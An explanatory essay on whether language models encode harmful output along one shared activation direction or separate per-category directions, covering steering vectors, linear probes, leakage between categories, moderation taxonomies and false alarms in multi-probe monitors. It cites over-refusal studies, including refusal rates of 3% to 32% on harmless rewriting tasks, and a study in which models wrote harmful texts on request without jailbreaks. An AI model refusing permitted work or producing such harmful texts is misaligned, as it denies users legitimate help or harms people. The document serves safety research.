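# One internal direction for all harmful output, or one for each category of harm

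## The question and the terms needed to follow it

A large language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To choose each token, the model passes the text so far through a stack of layers, and at every layer it computes a list of several thousand numbers for each token. Many properties of text, such as sentiment, truthfulness and harmful intent, correspond to fairly simple patterns in these numbers. Without retraining the model, anyone with access to its internals can use such a pattern to monitor it by reading the numbers while it runs, or to steer it by changing them.

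Harmful output includes threats, slurs, profanity, harassment, sexual material and instructions for crime, which have little in common in their wording. Researchers disagree about how far one internal pattern can represent all of them. A single pattern needs less data and gives the operator only one setting to choose. Separate patterns may allow finer control, but each needs its own examples, and the operator has more settings to get wrong.

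### Two comments and one score

In an invented example, a viewer comments under a video of a mountain rescue, "That was bloody brilliant, you mad bastard. Well done." Under a newspaper article, a reader writes to the journalist, "I know which school your daughter attends. It would be wise to withdraw this piece." The first comment is friendly despite the swearing, while the second is a threat in polite language.

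For nearly a decade, the usual tool for scoring such comments was Perspective API, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. According to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service will close at the end of 2026. Its main output is a toxicity score. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to drive someone out of a discussion. It also lists scores for insult, profanity, identity attack, threat and other attributes. Suppose such a scorer returned the following invented values, on a scale from 0 to 1.

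| Comment | Toxicity | Profanity | Threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly, with swearing | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.02 |
| Courteous, with a threat | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.90 |

A site that removes every comment scoring above 0.5 on toxicity deletes the congratulation and publishes the threat. Changing the threshold does not help because the congratulation scores higher than the threat, so any threshold low enough to remove the threat also removes the congratulation. With separate scores for threats and swearing, the site can remove threats and allow swearing, while a children's forum can remove both.

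The values in the table are invented, but Perspective has shown the same pattern on real inputs. Piedras, Rosenblatt and Wilkins (2023), in *Critical Perspectives*, report that it gave a toxicity score of 67.2% to a cheerful remark about a "freaking crazy" surfing feat and 11.6% to a line of blackmail. They wrote these examples to expose the tool's weaknesses, so the two scores don't show how often this happens. Separate scores help only if they are accurate. The threat score in the table is high for a threat that contains no rude words, but a poor threat detector would miss that threat, just as the toxicity score did. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, find that later research generally keeps only the toxicity score.

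### Activations and directions

The same choice arises inside the model. An *activation* is the list of numbers that a model computes for a token at a given layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model often used in this research, the list has 4,096 entries, so each activation x is a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions. A *direction* is a vector v in that space along which some property increases. If v is a direction for threats, activations from threatening text tend to lie further along v than activations from other text. The dot product v·x, which is the sum of the products of matching entries, then gives a threat score for the token.

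There are two common ways to find such a direction. Both start from labelled examples, and the choice of examples matters a good deal. Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, match each harmful prompt with a harmless one of nearly the same wording: a plan for a hidden indoor operation to grow cannabis, for instance, against a plan for a hidden indoor operation to grow heirloom tomatoes. The close match keeps topic and phrasing from passing for harm. The simpler method then averages the activations in each group and subtracts:

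v = (mean activation of harmful examples) − (mean activation of harmless examples)

The other method trains a *probe*, a simple classifier that predicts a property from activations. A linear probe computes w·x + b and converts the result into a probability. Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b until the predictions fit the labels. The weights form a vector in the same space as x, so w is also a direction.

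The two methods can disagree because the difference of means doesn't account for how widely examples scatter within each group. For example, if harmful examples in a two-dimensional space average one unit higher than harmless ones on both coordinates, the difference of means is (1, 1). But if the coordinates vary independently, with variance 4 for the first and 1 for the second in both groups, the first coordinate separates the groups less reliably. If the data are also bell-shaped, the best linear classifier divides each entry of the difference of means by that coordinate's variance, which gives (0.25, 1).

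*Cosine similarity* measures how closely two directions align:

cos(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Here ‖u‖ is the length of u. The cosine is 1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular directions and −1 for opposite ones. For (1, 1) and (0.25, 1) it is about 0.86. Unlike in two dimensions, two directions drawn at random in a space with many dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular. In 4,096 dimensions their cosine is usually within 0.03 of zero, so even a cosine of 0.3 between two harm directions would be a marked overlap.

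*Steering* means adding a multiple of a direction to the activation while the model runs:

x' = x + αv

The number α sets the strength and sign of the addition. If v points from harmless to harmful text, a negative α pushes the model away from harm. A related operation, directional ablation, removes the part of the activation that lies along v. It computes x' = x − (v̂·x)v̂, where v̂ is v rescaled to length 1. Addition shifts every activation by the same amount, whether or not the property was present, whereas ablation removes more from activations that have a larger component along v.

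A direction that works well for detecting a property may not work well for steering the model. A probe for threats might rely on the word "you", since threats address someone, but steering the model away from "you" would not make it less threatening. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, found this mismatch for truthfulness and sentiment but did not test harm. Accurate probes for each category are therefore weak evidence that steering each category separately will work.

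### Three designs

The simplest design uses one *pooled direction*, estimated from all kinds of harm together. If every harmful example has its own harmless partner, the pooled difference of means is exactly the average of each category's difference, weighted by the number of examples in that category. The direction therefore depends on the mix of examples. A collection with ninety profane comments for every threat gives a direction that mostly tracks profanity, whatever it is called, and steering against it would have roughly the same effect on the two invented comments as the toxicity score did.

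Another design gives each kind of harm its own *category direction*, such as v_threat or v_profanity, with its own strength α. An operator can suppress threats and leave profanity alone by setting the strength for profanity to zero. The operator must also decide when each direction applies. Constantly steering against every direction disturbs the model more than steering against one, so some systems add a *gate*, a test that determines whether to steer at all for each input.

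The remaining design splits each category direction into a *shared component*, which several categories have in common, and a part specific to the category. Park and colleagues use the pooled direction as the shared component. With ĝ for the pooled direction rescaled to length 1, the specific part is

r_c = v_c − (v_c·ĝ)ĝ

The formula removes from v_c everything that lies along ĝ. If ĝ is (1, 0) and the threat direction is (0.6, 0.8), the part specific to threats is (0, 0.8). Steering can then use both kinds of part at once:

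x' = x + α₀ĝ + α₁r₁ + α₂r₂ + …

All the changes this equation can produce form a *subspace*, the set of all combinations of its directions. Two directions that do not line up span a plane, and each additional independent direction adds a dimension. The subspace contains the other designs as special cases. Setting every strength except α₀ to zero leaves pooled steering, and a suitable α₀ and α₁ reproduce the full direction for the first category. The dispute is therefore more about how many strengths the available data can determine, and whether the extra ones improve control, than about what each design could express.

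The category-specific part, r_c, is perpendicular to ĝ at the layer where the split is calculated, but later layers transform and mix their inputs, so the two may not stay separate. Park and colleagues found that adding a category-specific part usually raised the general harm signal in later layers. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) also distinguishes perpendicular directions from independent ones, in its case for refusal.

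### Harmful text, harmful requests and refusals

Much of the evidence on these designs concerns three different things with similar names: harmful text a model writes, harmful requests it receives, and its refusals. Moderation tools already distinguish them. For example, the classifier in *WildGuard* (2024) separately labels whether the user's request is harmful, whether the reply is a refusal, and whether the reply is harmful.

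A request can be harmless even when the prompt contains harmful text. If a moderator pastes in a hateful post and asks a model to rewrite it without the hate, refusing is a mistake. For this reason, Im, Yuan and Färber (2026), in *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models*, define toxic content, inadmissible request and refusal as three separate yes-or-no functions. They report refusal rates between 3% and 32% on such rewriting tasks, counting replies that complied but added a moral lecture as refusals. A harmless request can also lead to a harmful reply. Hu, Wei and Atluri (2026), in *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk*, compared human severity ratings of prompts and replies, and found that 32 of the 40 replies rated worse than their prompts followed a prompt rated safe.

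In the model's activations, a *harmfulness direction* tracks whether the model treats an input as harmful, and a *refusal direction* tracks whether it declines to answer. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives experimental evidence that the two differ. The usual training examples make the two hard to tell apart. Park and colleagues, for instance, keep only pairs in which the model refuses the harmful prompt and answers the harmless one, so harm and refusal always occur together in their data and the labels alone cannot separate them. They rely instead on position, taking activations at the last token of the user's instruction, where Zhao and colleagues had located harmfulness.

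All this limits what a given result can establish. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) reports that one direction switches refusal on and off. This finding is about the decision to decline, so threats and slurs could still have quite different directions of their own. A direction for harmful requests also may not work on harmful text. A request for a phishing email may contain no offensive words, and the email, if the model writes it, will be polite.

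### Outcomes for judging the designs

The first thing to measure is the *reduction in harm for each category*, which is the share of outputs that raters assign to the category before steering minus the share afterwards. A total can hide an increase in one category. If steering cuts profane outputs from 30% to 5% but raises threatening ones from 4% to 6%, the sum falls from 34% to 11% even though the more serious harm has increased.

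*Over-refusal* is refusing a harmless request or needlessly altering the answer to it. A model over-refuses if it declines to help write the mountain-rescue congratulation, or if it removes the swearing the user asked for without saying so.

*Leakage* is a change in one category of harm caused by an intervention aimed at another. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, measures the equivalent quantity for behaviours such as flattery and refusal by steering behaviour i and recording the change in behaviour j. In terms of harm rates H:

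leakage from i to j = H_j (while steering i) − H_j (without steering)

The sign of the leakage matters. If steering against threats also reduces swearing, the leakage is negative, which would suit a children's forum but not a novelist. *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) uses a related measure called entanglement, which is the square root of the average squared change across all untargeted tests. Entanglement measures the size of the side effects but not their sign, so a welcome change raises it as much as an unwelcome one of the same size.

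The last outcome is *text quality*, which matters because a model that produces gibberish would also count as harmless. *CircuitSteer* (2026) notes that two methods with similar reductions in toxicity can produce very different text. *GAPS* (2026) reports toxicity alongside perplexity, a measure of how improbable a language model finds the text, and scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Comparisons also need a common limit on side effects, or the design that intervenes most strongly will appear to be the best. Sadeghi and Becker compare directions at a fixed amount of disturbance to the model's predictions on neutral sentences, while Raj allows a loss of at most 1, 3 or 5 percentage points on standard benchmarks.

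All the harm measures depend on who or what assigns the labels. Language models are now replacing Perspective in that role, and they make their own errors. Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, found that Claude Haiku flagged 12% of harmless news comments that didn't contain the word "you" and 51% of those that used it four or more times. With such a rater, a steering method could appear to reduce harassment just by making the model address people less often.

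## How annotators and moderation systems divide harmful text

### The Jigsaw comments

Many toxicity directions derive from one set of human labels. In 2017 Jigsaw released a collection of comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages for the Toxic Comment Classification Challenge, a public competition. *DAPI* (Cho, Kim and Ko, 2025) uses this collection to build a separate steering vector for each kind of toxicity. It reports 159,571 comments, of which human raters marked 15,294 as toxic. Raters could add more specific labels, and one comment can have several.

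| Label | Comments | Comments for each threat |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic (overall) | 15,294 | 32.0 |
| Obscene | 8,449 | 17.7 |
| Insult | 7,877 | 16.5 |
| Identity attack | 1,405 | 2.9 |
| Threat | 478 | 1.0 |

There is also a label for severe toxicity. Any pooled direction built from these comments reflects their mix of categories, and the rare categories are hard to study. Cho and colleagues set aside a tenth of the data for validation, which leaves only about 48 threats for testing a threat vector.

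The totals also imply a good deal of overlap between labels. According to Cho and colleagues, 5,707 toxic comments fit none of the four specific labels in the table, so 9,587 carry at least one. The four labels were applied 18,209 times, an average of up to 1.9 for each of these comments, depending on how many went to comments that raters did not also mark as toxic. Obscenity and insult account for 90% of the specific labels, so most of the overlap is probably between those two. If the same comments supply the examples for both, the two directions will look alike even if the model represents insult and obscenity differently.

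The 5,707 comments without a specific label make up 37% of the toxic ones, so the four categories leave out much of what raters objected to. Jigsaw's instructions did little to define the boundaries between categories. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Jigsaw defined each attribute in a single sentence and never explained how the attributes relate to toxicity as a whole. They also found that the published definition requires a toxic comment to be both rude and likely to drive people away, whereas raters were told that either was enough. These choices carry over to later tools such as Detoxify, a popular open classifier trained on Jigsaw's competition data. According to its documentation, Detoxify scores profanity as toxic whatever the writer's tone or intent.

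### The case for a single scale

The best case for a single scale comes from the Measuring Hate Speech project at the University of California, Berkeley. In *Constructing interval variables via faceted Rasch measurement and multitask deep learning*, Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020) treat hatefulness as a matter of degree. Their proposed scale runs from supportive remarks about a group, through neutral ones, to bias, hostility, dehumanisation, violence and genocide.

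Annotators answered ten questions about each comment rather than placing it on this scale themselves. The questions covered, for example, how disrespectful or insulting the comment was, whether it dehumanised a group, and whether it called for violence or genocide. The last question was whether the comment was hate speech. The resulting dataset, described in *The Measuring Hate Speech Corpus* (Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues, 2022), contains 50,070 comments from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit, with answers from 11,143 annotators in the United States.

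To combine the answers, the project used *item response theory*, a family of statistical models developed for exams. An exam model estimates a student's ability from answers to questions of varying difficulty. Here the comment takes the place of the student, and a question is "difficult" if only a very hateful comment would get a high rating on it. The project's version, a Rasch model, is

log(p_k / p_(k−1)) = θ − δ − α − τ_k

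The left side is the log odds that a rater picks answer k over the next milder answer. θ is the hatefulness of the comment, δ is the difficulty of the question, and α is the severity of the rater. A severe rater needs more convincing before calling a comment hateful. τ_k adjusts for how hard it is to reach answer k in particular.

The estimated difficulties were −0.94 for insult and 2.22 for violence. If we treat each question as a yes-or-no choice and ignore τ, a comment with θ = 1.5 and a rater of average severity (α = 0) give log odds of a yes of 2.44 for insult and −0.72 for violence, or probabilities of 92% and 33%. With a more severe rater (α = 1), the probabilities fall to 81% and 15%.

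Each comment has only one θ, so the model assumes a single dimension. For a given set of raters and questions, a comment's score therefore depends only on the sum of its ratings, whichever questions the points came from. Suppose one comment is full of crude insults against a religious group, and another says politely that the group's members should expect a fire at their place of worship. If the two comments have the same total, they get the same score. The polite threat would fit the model badly, because under the model violent comments should also be insulting, but the score would not show this.

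The table gives the estimates for five of the ten questions. *Infit* measures how well the real ratings fit the model by comparing their scatter around the model's predictions with the scatter expected under the model. A value of 1 means the two are equal, and Kennedy and colleagues accept values from 0.7 to 1.3.

| Question | Difficulty | Infit | Correlation with the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respect | −2.26 | 0.94 | 0.85 |
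| Insult | −0.94 | 0.96 | 0.84 |
| Dehumanisation | 0.61 | 1.09 | 0.60 |
| Violence | 2.22 | 0.91 | 0.51 |
| Genocide | 3.11 | 0.85 | 0.44 |

All ten questions fell within the accepted range, and their difficulties matched the order the team had predicted. A revised version of the paper, *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* (2020), reports a reliability of 94%, enough to distinguish five or six levels of hatefulness. Every pair of questions correlated positively, with correlations ranging from 0.31 to 0.93, the highest being between violence and genocide.

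This is good evidence that a single score is useful, but weaker evidence that hatefulness has only one dimension. High reliability means the scores are stable, but a stable score can still mix two things. The project also selected and recoded its data with the model in mind. Sachdeva and colleagues explain that Rasch measurement calls for data that fit the model, whereas most statistical methods look for a model that fits the data. After exclusions, 8,472 annotators and 39,565 comments remained. Many exclusions were ordinary quality control, such as dropping people who finished too quickly, but one criterion was how well a rater's answers agreed with the model. The team also merged answer options, reducing the questions on dehumanisation, violence and genocide from five options to two. They decided against factor analysis, which could have tested for a second dimension, partly because it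 treats ordered answers as exact quantities.

If there is a second dimension, the questions about violence and genocide are the most likely to measure it. Sachdeva and colleagues found that these two questions correlated strongly with each other and only weakly with the rest. They take this as support for the scale, because neighbouring questions should correlate most. But the same pattern would appear if calls for violence were a separate dimension, and the rarity of such comments would lower the correlations in either case. Kennedy and colleagues also scored example comments chosen to represent each level of the scale. Hostility scored close to dehumanisation, and violence close to genocide, so they suggest merging each pair.

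The annotators often disagreed. Their agreement on the ten questions was generally below 0.5 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. They agreed more on whether a comment was hate speech than on the components of hate speech, which seems to favour an overall judgement. But some of that advantage probably comes from the format, because the overall question offered three answers and the others five, and agreement on the others rose once the team merged their options. Annotators agreed better on whom a comment targeted, with an alpha above 0.6 for every kind of identity except age. The model also gives each annotator only one severity value, so it can't represent a pattern that Sachdeva and colleagues found in a separate analysis of the same data, where people were more likely to see hate in comments about groups they belonged to.

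Interviews suggest that people consider many things when they judge hate speech. *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers* (2021) reports interviews with seven researchers who had experience of hate speech, as targets or as scholars, about how they recognise it. Ten specialists sorted the themes into eight facets, including the speaker, the target, the context, the intention and the style of language. These facets are a better argument against a simple definition of hate speech than against a single scale, because someone can weigh all eight and still reach one verdict.

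The scale also covers only one kind of harm. Annotators who saw no identity group in a comment skipped most of the questions, so the scale could not be used to rate the threat to the journalist in the earlier example or instructions for a crime.

Kennedy and colleagues then trained two versions of a language model, RoBERTa, to score new comments. One predicted the hate score directly, while the other predicted the answers to the ten questions and then combined them. Their predictions correlated almost equally well with the human-derived score, at 0.839 and 0.843 respectively. Human ratings that fit one scale are therefore compatible with a model that keeps ten quantities separate, so determining how a language model represents harm requires examining its activations.

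A narrower score can perform worse than a broader one. Perspective's toxicity score correlated with the hate scale at 0.655, while its identity-attack score correlated at only 0.423, even though identity attack is by definition closer to hate speech.

### What moderation systems score

Companies that sell or host language models have mostly settled on separate scores. The table compares four services.

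| Service | Separate results | Overall result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation endpoint | 13 categories, each with a yes-or-no flag and a score from 0 to 1 | A flag that is on if any category is flagged |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 4 categories, each at one of 4 severity levels | None |
| Gemini safety filters | A probability and a severity for each category | None |
| Perspective API | Scores for threat, insult, profanity and other attributes | A toxicity score |

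Only Perspective has an overall score of its own. OpenAI's overall flag summarizes the separate category decisions. According to a note in OpenAI's software library, it shows whether any category is flagged. A model could similarly keep separate harm directions and still produce one yes-or-no answer.

Separate results for each category allow separate thresholds. In Google's *Safety settings*, each setting pairs one harm category with a blocking threshold. Under the defaults in an older version of that page, Google blocked derogatory and toxic text even at a low probability of harm, but sexual, violent and dangerous text only at medium probability or higher. Microsoft's default text filter in Azure uses the same threshold for all its categories, blocking hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm at medium severity and above.

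The probability that a text is harmful is distinct from the severity of the harm. A filter can assign a high probability to a mild insult and a lower one to an ambiguous message that might be a death threat. According to Google's *Safety and content filters*, its cloud service uses both measures by default, and operators can switch to probability alone. The distinction also applies to activations, because a probe trained on yes-or-no labels estimates how likely a text is to be harmful, and that estimate may not rise with severity.

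The companies all use categories but draw them differently. Perspective has a single attribute for threats, while OpenAI's *Moderation* guide divides them by target. Its "harassment/threatening" category covers threats against anyone, and "hate/threatening" covers threats against groups defined by traits such as race or religion. In the guide's example, hateful remarks about chess players count as harassment. Microsoft lists bullying and intimidation under both violence and self-harm, and vulgar content under sexual material. OpenAI has no category for profanity, so the friendly swearing in the mountain-rescue comment has no obvious place in its system.

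Some of these boundaries follow law and company policy. Moderators have good reasons to treat an attack on a religion differently from an attack on chess players, but a language model might represent the hostility in both the same way. The number of categories in a moderation policy is therefore a poor guide to how many directions a model needs. The categories do show that operators want to control some harms independently, so a steering method can replace a filter only if it allows the same control.

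Scores from these services also change over time. Perspective API is still running ahead of its closure, but it stopped taking requests from new users after February. An earlier version of it scored RealToxicityPrompts, a standard set of prompts for testing whether models write toxic text. Hartmann and colleagues report that when other researchers rescored the set with a later version, about 10,000 prompts moved from toxic to non-toxic and 232 moved the other way. OpenAI likewise warns that policies based on its category scores may need recalibration as it upgrades the underlying model. Two steering experiments graded in different years may therefore have used different definitions of toxicity under the same name.

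### Categories in what models write

Wikipedia comments and social media posts contain little of what worries developers today, such as working malware or forged medical records. *HarmProfile* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2026) collected over 80,000 harmful texts from 23 recent models and sorted them into 15 categories and 57 subcategories. The researchers asked each model to write test cases for a safety classifier, and the models produced harmful examples without jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards).

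The models were most harmful in different categories. On a scale from 0 to 1 that combines an automatic harmfulness score with comparisons judged by GPT-4o-mini, Grok 4.1 Fast scored 0.87 for helping with jailbreaks and 0.35 for copyright violations, while GLM-5.1 scored 0.91 for financial scams and 0.47 for dehumanising text. An average over categories would hide these differences. The exact values are somewhat uncertain because the two components of the score correlated at only 0.41.

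Texts in the same category also varied between models. When writing harassment, Grok tended to use sexualised insults and slurs, while Gemma and GLM compared people to rubbish and filth. DeepSeek wrote step-by-step guides to harassing someone. A "harassment direction" estimated from DeepSeek's texts might mostly track instructions, and one estimated from Grok's might mostly track slurs. Automatic generation can also miss parts of a category. DeepSeek V4 Flash almost stopped producing new themes after about 3,000 hateful texts, but it then produced valid examples for all 100 additional topics the researchers gave it.

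Ma and colleagues converted the texts into vectors with an embedding model, which places texts of similar meaning close together, and plotted them in two dimensions. Hate, privacy violations and sexual content formed tight, well-separated groups, while fraud and illicit activity spread more widely and partly overlapped with other categories. The experiment's design probably sharpened the groups, because the researchers gave each subcategory its own classifier and asked for texts to match. Two-dimensional plots can also exaggerate the gaps between groups. Even if the gaps are real, the vectors describe the topics of finished texts, so sexual content and financial fraud would be far apart whether or not the models that wrote them use the same internal direction for both.

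## What geometry predicts: shared parts, leakage and false alarms

Two kinds of harm can be very different in topic and still have overlapping directions inside a model. Steering against one then also moves the activations along the other's direction. The cosine between the two directions determines how far, so published cosines can help predict some of these side effects before anyone runs a steering experiment.

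Cho and colleagues report the following cosines between their probes for four Jigsaw categories in GPT-2 Large, a small model from 2019.

| | Insult | Obscene | Identity attack | Threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insult | 1 | 0.756 | 0.438 | 0.251 |
| Obscene | 0.756 | 1 | 0.324 | 0.181 |
| Identity attack | 0.438 | 0.324 | 1 | 0.341 |
| Threat | 0.251 | 0.181 | 0.341 | 1 |

An activation in GPT-2 Large has 1,280 entries, so unrelated directions would usually have cosines within about 0.06 of zero. All six pairs overlap far more than that. The worked examples in this section are illustrations that take the six values as exact and treat the model as linear.

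### The part that all four share

When the category directions v_i and the shared direction ĝ all have length 1, the earlier split into shared and specific parts becomes

v_i = a_i ĝ + r_i

Here a_i is the cosine between v_i and ĝ. Because the specific parts are perpendicular to ĝ, multiplying out two such directions gives

cos(v_i, v_j) = a_i a_j + r_i·r_j

Two harms can therefore overlap only because both contain the shared part, or partly because their specific parts are also similar. If a_i is 0.8, a_j is 0.5 and the specific parts are perpendicular, the cosine is 0.40. If the specific parts instead have a dot product of 0.2, the cosine is 0.60.

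We can use the GPT-2 cosines to check which of these is happening. If all the specific parts were perpendicular, every cosine would equal a_i a_j, and the product of the two cosines would be the same however we split the four categories into two pairs. Pairing insult with identity attack and obscene with threat gives 0.079, and pairing insult with threat and obscene with identity attack gives 0.081. But pairing insult with obscene and identity attack with threat gives 0.258.

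One shared component is therefore not enough. The simplest explanation is that insult and obscenity share an additional component, which would fit the heavy overlap of those two labels in the Jigsaw data. In that case, the component shared by all four categories contributes only about 0.24 of the 0.756 cosine between insult and obscenity. The same numbers would also fit an additional link between identity attack and threat.

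The cosine between two probes also depends on how researchers train the probes. When Cho and colleagues added a penalty for overlap, the cosine between insult and threat fell from 0.251 to 0.020, while probe accuracy fell only from 76% to 75%. The cosine between insult and obscenity fell much less, from 0.756 to 0.705. A modest overlap between two probes is thus weak evidence that the model itself connects the two harms.

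### Leakage and the cost of preventing it

Call the dot product of an activation with a category direction of length 1 the *reading* for that category. Steering by α units along v_i changes the reading for category j by

change in reading j = α (v_i·v_j) = α cos(v_i, v_j)

The geometry predicts that steering 10 units against obscenity lowers the obscenity reading by 10, the insult reading by 7.6, the identity-attack reading by 3.2 and the threat reading by 1.8. The prediction is symmetric, so steering 10 units against threats also lowers the obscenity reading by 1.8. Leakage in what the model writes may not be symmetric.

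An operator can avoid this leakage by steering along a different vector. Suppose the aim is to lower the insult reading by 1 and leave the obscenity reading alone. With u for insult, w for obscenity and c for their cosine, the shortest vector that does so is

d = (u − cw) / (1 − c²)

This vector has a dot product of 1 with u and 0 with w. Its length is 1/√(1 − c²), whereas a vector along u would only need a length of 1. The required length is 1.53 for insult against obscenity, but only 1.02 for threat against obscenity. Holding all three other readings fixed takes a length of 1.61 for insult and 1.07 for threat. The required length grows steeply as the directions converge, reaching 3.2 at a cosine of 0.95.

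The extra length matters because there is a limit to how strongly a model can be steered. Gangloff (2026), in *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, steered two models along directions for mathematical concepts. In the 7-billion-parameter model, adding a vector had the intended effect on the reading only when the vector was between 0.36 and 0.55 times the typical length of an activation. At higher strengths, the text became incoherent. The top of that range is 1.53 times the bottom, so separating two directions as close as insult and obscenity would use all of it. In the 32-billion-parameter model, the range was wider, from 0.15 to 0.55.

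### What a pooled direction tracks

We can see how much the mix of examples affects a pooled direction by averaging the four GPT-2 directions twice, once weighted by the Jigsaw label counts given earlier and once with equal weights. The table shows the cosine between each category's direction and each pooled direction.

| Category | Weighted by Jigsaw counts | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Insult | 0.93 | 0.83 |
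| Obscene | 0.93 | 0.77 |
| Identity attack | 0.48 | 0.72 |
| Threat | 0.28 | 0.61 |

With the Jigsaw mix, lowering the threat reading by 1 takes 3.6 units of steering along the pooled direction, which also lowers the insult reading by 3.4. Steering along the threat direction takes only 1 unit and lowers the insult reading by 0.25. Balancing the categories in the mix improves the pooled direction a good deal. The same change in the threat reading then takes 1.65 units and lowers the insult reading by 1.4.

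A probe trained on the combined labels would not match this average exactly, because the exact averaging holds only for differences of means. It would probably still give little weight to threats, which make up 2.6% of the specific labels.

The mix also determines what counts as specific to a category. When the pooled direction ĝ uses Jigsaw weights, the specific part of the threat direction has length 0.96, so nearly all of it is specific. With equal weights, the length is 0.80. Park and colleagues drew about equally from all 11 of their categories to compute their pooled direction, and a different mix would have given them different category-specific parts from the same data.

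With the equally weighted ĝ, subtracting 10 times the threat-specific part r_threat lowers the threat reading by 6.3 but raises the obscenity reading by 2.9, the insult reading by 2.5 and the identity-attack reading by 0.9. These changes must add up to zero because r_threat is perpendicular to the sum of the four directions. An operator who removes only what is specific to threats should therefore expect some increase in the other readings, and can cancel it by also steering against ĝ.

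### False alarms

Separate directions are attractive for monitoring too, but every additional detector brings its own mistakes. Suppose a system blocks a prompt whenever any of its m detectors responds, and each detector has a false alarm rate of p on harmless prompts. If the errors are independent, the system's false alarm rate is

1 − (1 − p)^m

If each of n detectors independently raises a false alarm with probability p, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − (1 − p)^n. When p is 1%, that chance is 4.9% with 5 detectors and 42.5% with 55. *Platform Trials* (Nguyen, Hees and Hofner, 2023) applies the same formula to clinical trials that test several treatments at once.

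*Death by a Thousand Directions* (Shah, Angeline and colleagues, 2025) trained 55 probes, one for each subcategory of harm, and combined them by taking the highest score. The combined classifier recognised most school maths problems as harmless, so its actual false alarm rate on those was well below 42.5%. But maths problems are easy to tell from harmful requests, and a question about killing weeds would be a harder test.

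Real detectors are rarely independent. If all the directions contain a large shared part, a harmless prompt that sets off one detector will often set off several. This overlap lowers the overall false-alarm rate, which would be 1% for any number of identical detectors, but makes multiple false alarms more likely. Nguyen and colleagues found both effects when they simulated three ineffective treatments, each tested at a 5% error rate. The chance of at least one false positive was 14.0% with separate control groups and 12.5% with a common one, while the chance of two or more was higher with the common group. Requiring two detectors to agree before blocking therefore prevents fewer false alarms when the detectors overlap. With five detectors at 1%, two or more would respond to about 0.1% of harmless prompts if the detectors were independent and 1% if they were identical.

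Stricter thresholds can lower the overall false alarm rate. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the allowed rate by the number of detectors. To stay within 1% overall, each of 5 detectors may have a false alarm rate of 0.2%, and each of 55 may have 0.018%. This works however much the detectors' false alarms overlap, but it is stricter than necessary when they do. An operator with enough harmless prompts can instead record the highest score any detector gives each prompt and set a common threshold that only 1% of these scores exceed.

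Stricter thresholds also miss more harm. Suppose that readings on harmless text follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, and that text from each harm category lies 3 units further along its own direction. A single detector with a 1% false alarm rate then catches 75% of its category. If 5 detectors split the 1% equally, each catches 55% of its category, and if 55 detectors split it, each catches 29%.

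Whether separate detectors are worth this drawback depends on how badly a pooled detector performs. The catch rates below follow from these assumptions and the GPT-2 cosines, with each whole system's false alarm rate held to 1% or less.

| System | Insults caught | Threats caught |
|---|---|---|
| One pooled direction, Jigsaw mix | 68% | 7% |
| One pooled direction, equal mix | 57% | 30% |
| Four separate detectors | about 60% | about 60% |

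Insults dominate the Jigsaw pool, so the pooled detector works better on them than a separate detector with a stricter threshold. Separate detectors work much better on threats, even when the pool is balanced.

Separate detectors also let the operator divide the false alarms unequally. If the operator allows a false-alarm rate of 0.7% for the threat detector and 0.1% for each of the other three, the threat detector catches 71% of threats, and each of the others catches 46% of its own category.

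### Overlap created by the measurement

All these predictions depend on the cosines, and a common way of estimating directions produces high cosines even when the categories share no concept of harm. Researchers often subtract the mean activation for a single set of harmless prompts from the mean for each harm category, so every resulting direction contains the same baseline.

To see the effect, let the mean activation for category i be m + e_i, where m is a common centre and e_i is the displacement caused by that category's topics and style. Let the mean for the harmless baseline be m + e₀. Assume that all these displacements are independent and have the same length s. In a space with thousands of dimensions they will be nearly perpendicular, so their dot products with one another are close to zero. Then

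v_i = e_i − e₀

v_i·v_j = e_i·e_j − e_i·e₀ − e₀·e_j + e₀·e₀ ≈ s²

‖v_i‖² ≈ s² + s² = 2s²

cos(v_i, v_j) ≈ s² / 2s² = 0.5

This derivation does not depend on the categories being harmful. Directions for cooking, tennis and tax law would also have cosines near 0.5. If the baseline lies twice as far from the centre as the category means do, the cosine rises to 0.8.

Clinical trials have an exact counterpart. When several treatments share a control group of the same size as each treatment group, their test statistics have a correlation of 0.5, a result that Nguyen and colleagues trace to Charles Dunnett in 1955. A larger control group reduces the correlation, because the shared error comes from chance differences between patients. More harmless prompts will similarly reduce sampling error, but they won't help if the baseline differs in subject from the harmful prompts, as it would if every harmless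 prompt asked for a recipe.

Gangloff found that directions for different mathematical concepts had average cosines between 0.68 and 0.84 across four models when they were computed with a single baseline. Subtracting the mean of all the concepts instead brought the average to about zero. The baseline also affected steering. In the larger model, adding the single-baseline direction for a broad concept raised the reading for that concept by 0.27 standard deviations and the reading for a narrower concept within it by 0.23. With the mean-subtracted direction, the increases were 0.20 and 0.05, so much of the apparent leakage had come from the baseline.

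Studies of harm can have the same problem. Shah and colleagues contrasted all 55 of their subcategories with the same ten everyday instructions. If sharing those instructions were enough to give the 55 directions pairwise cosines of 0.5, a single component would account for 51% of their total squared length. The derivation applies to differences of means, so it is only a rough guide for trained probes such as theirs.

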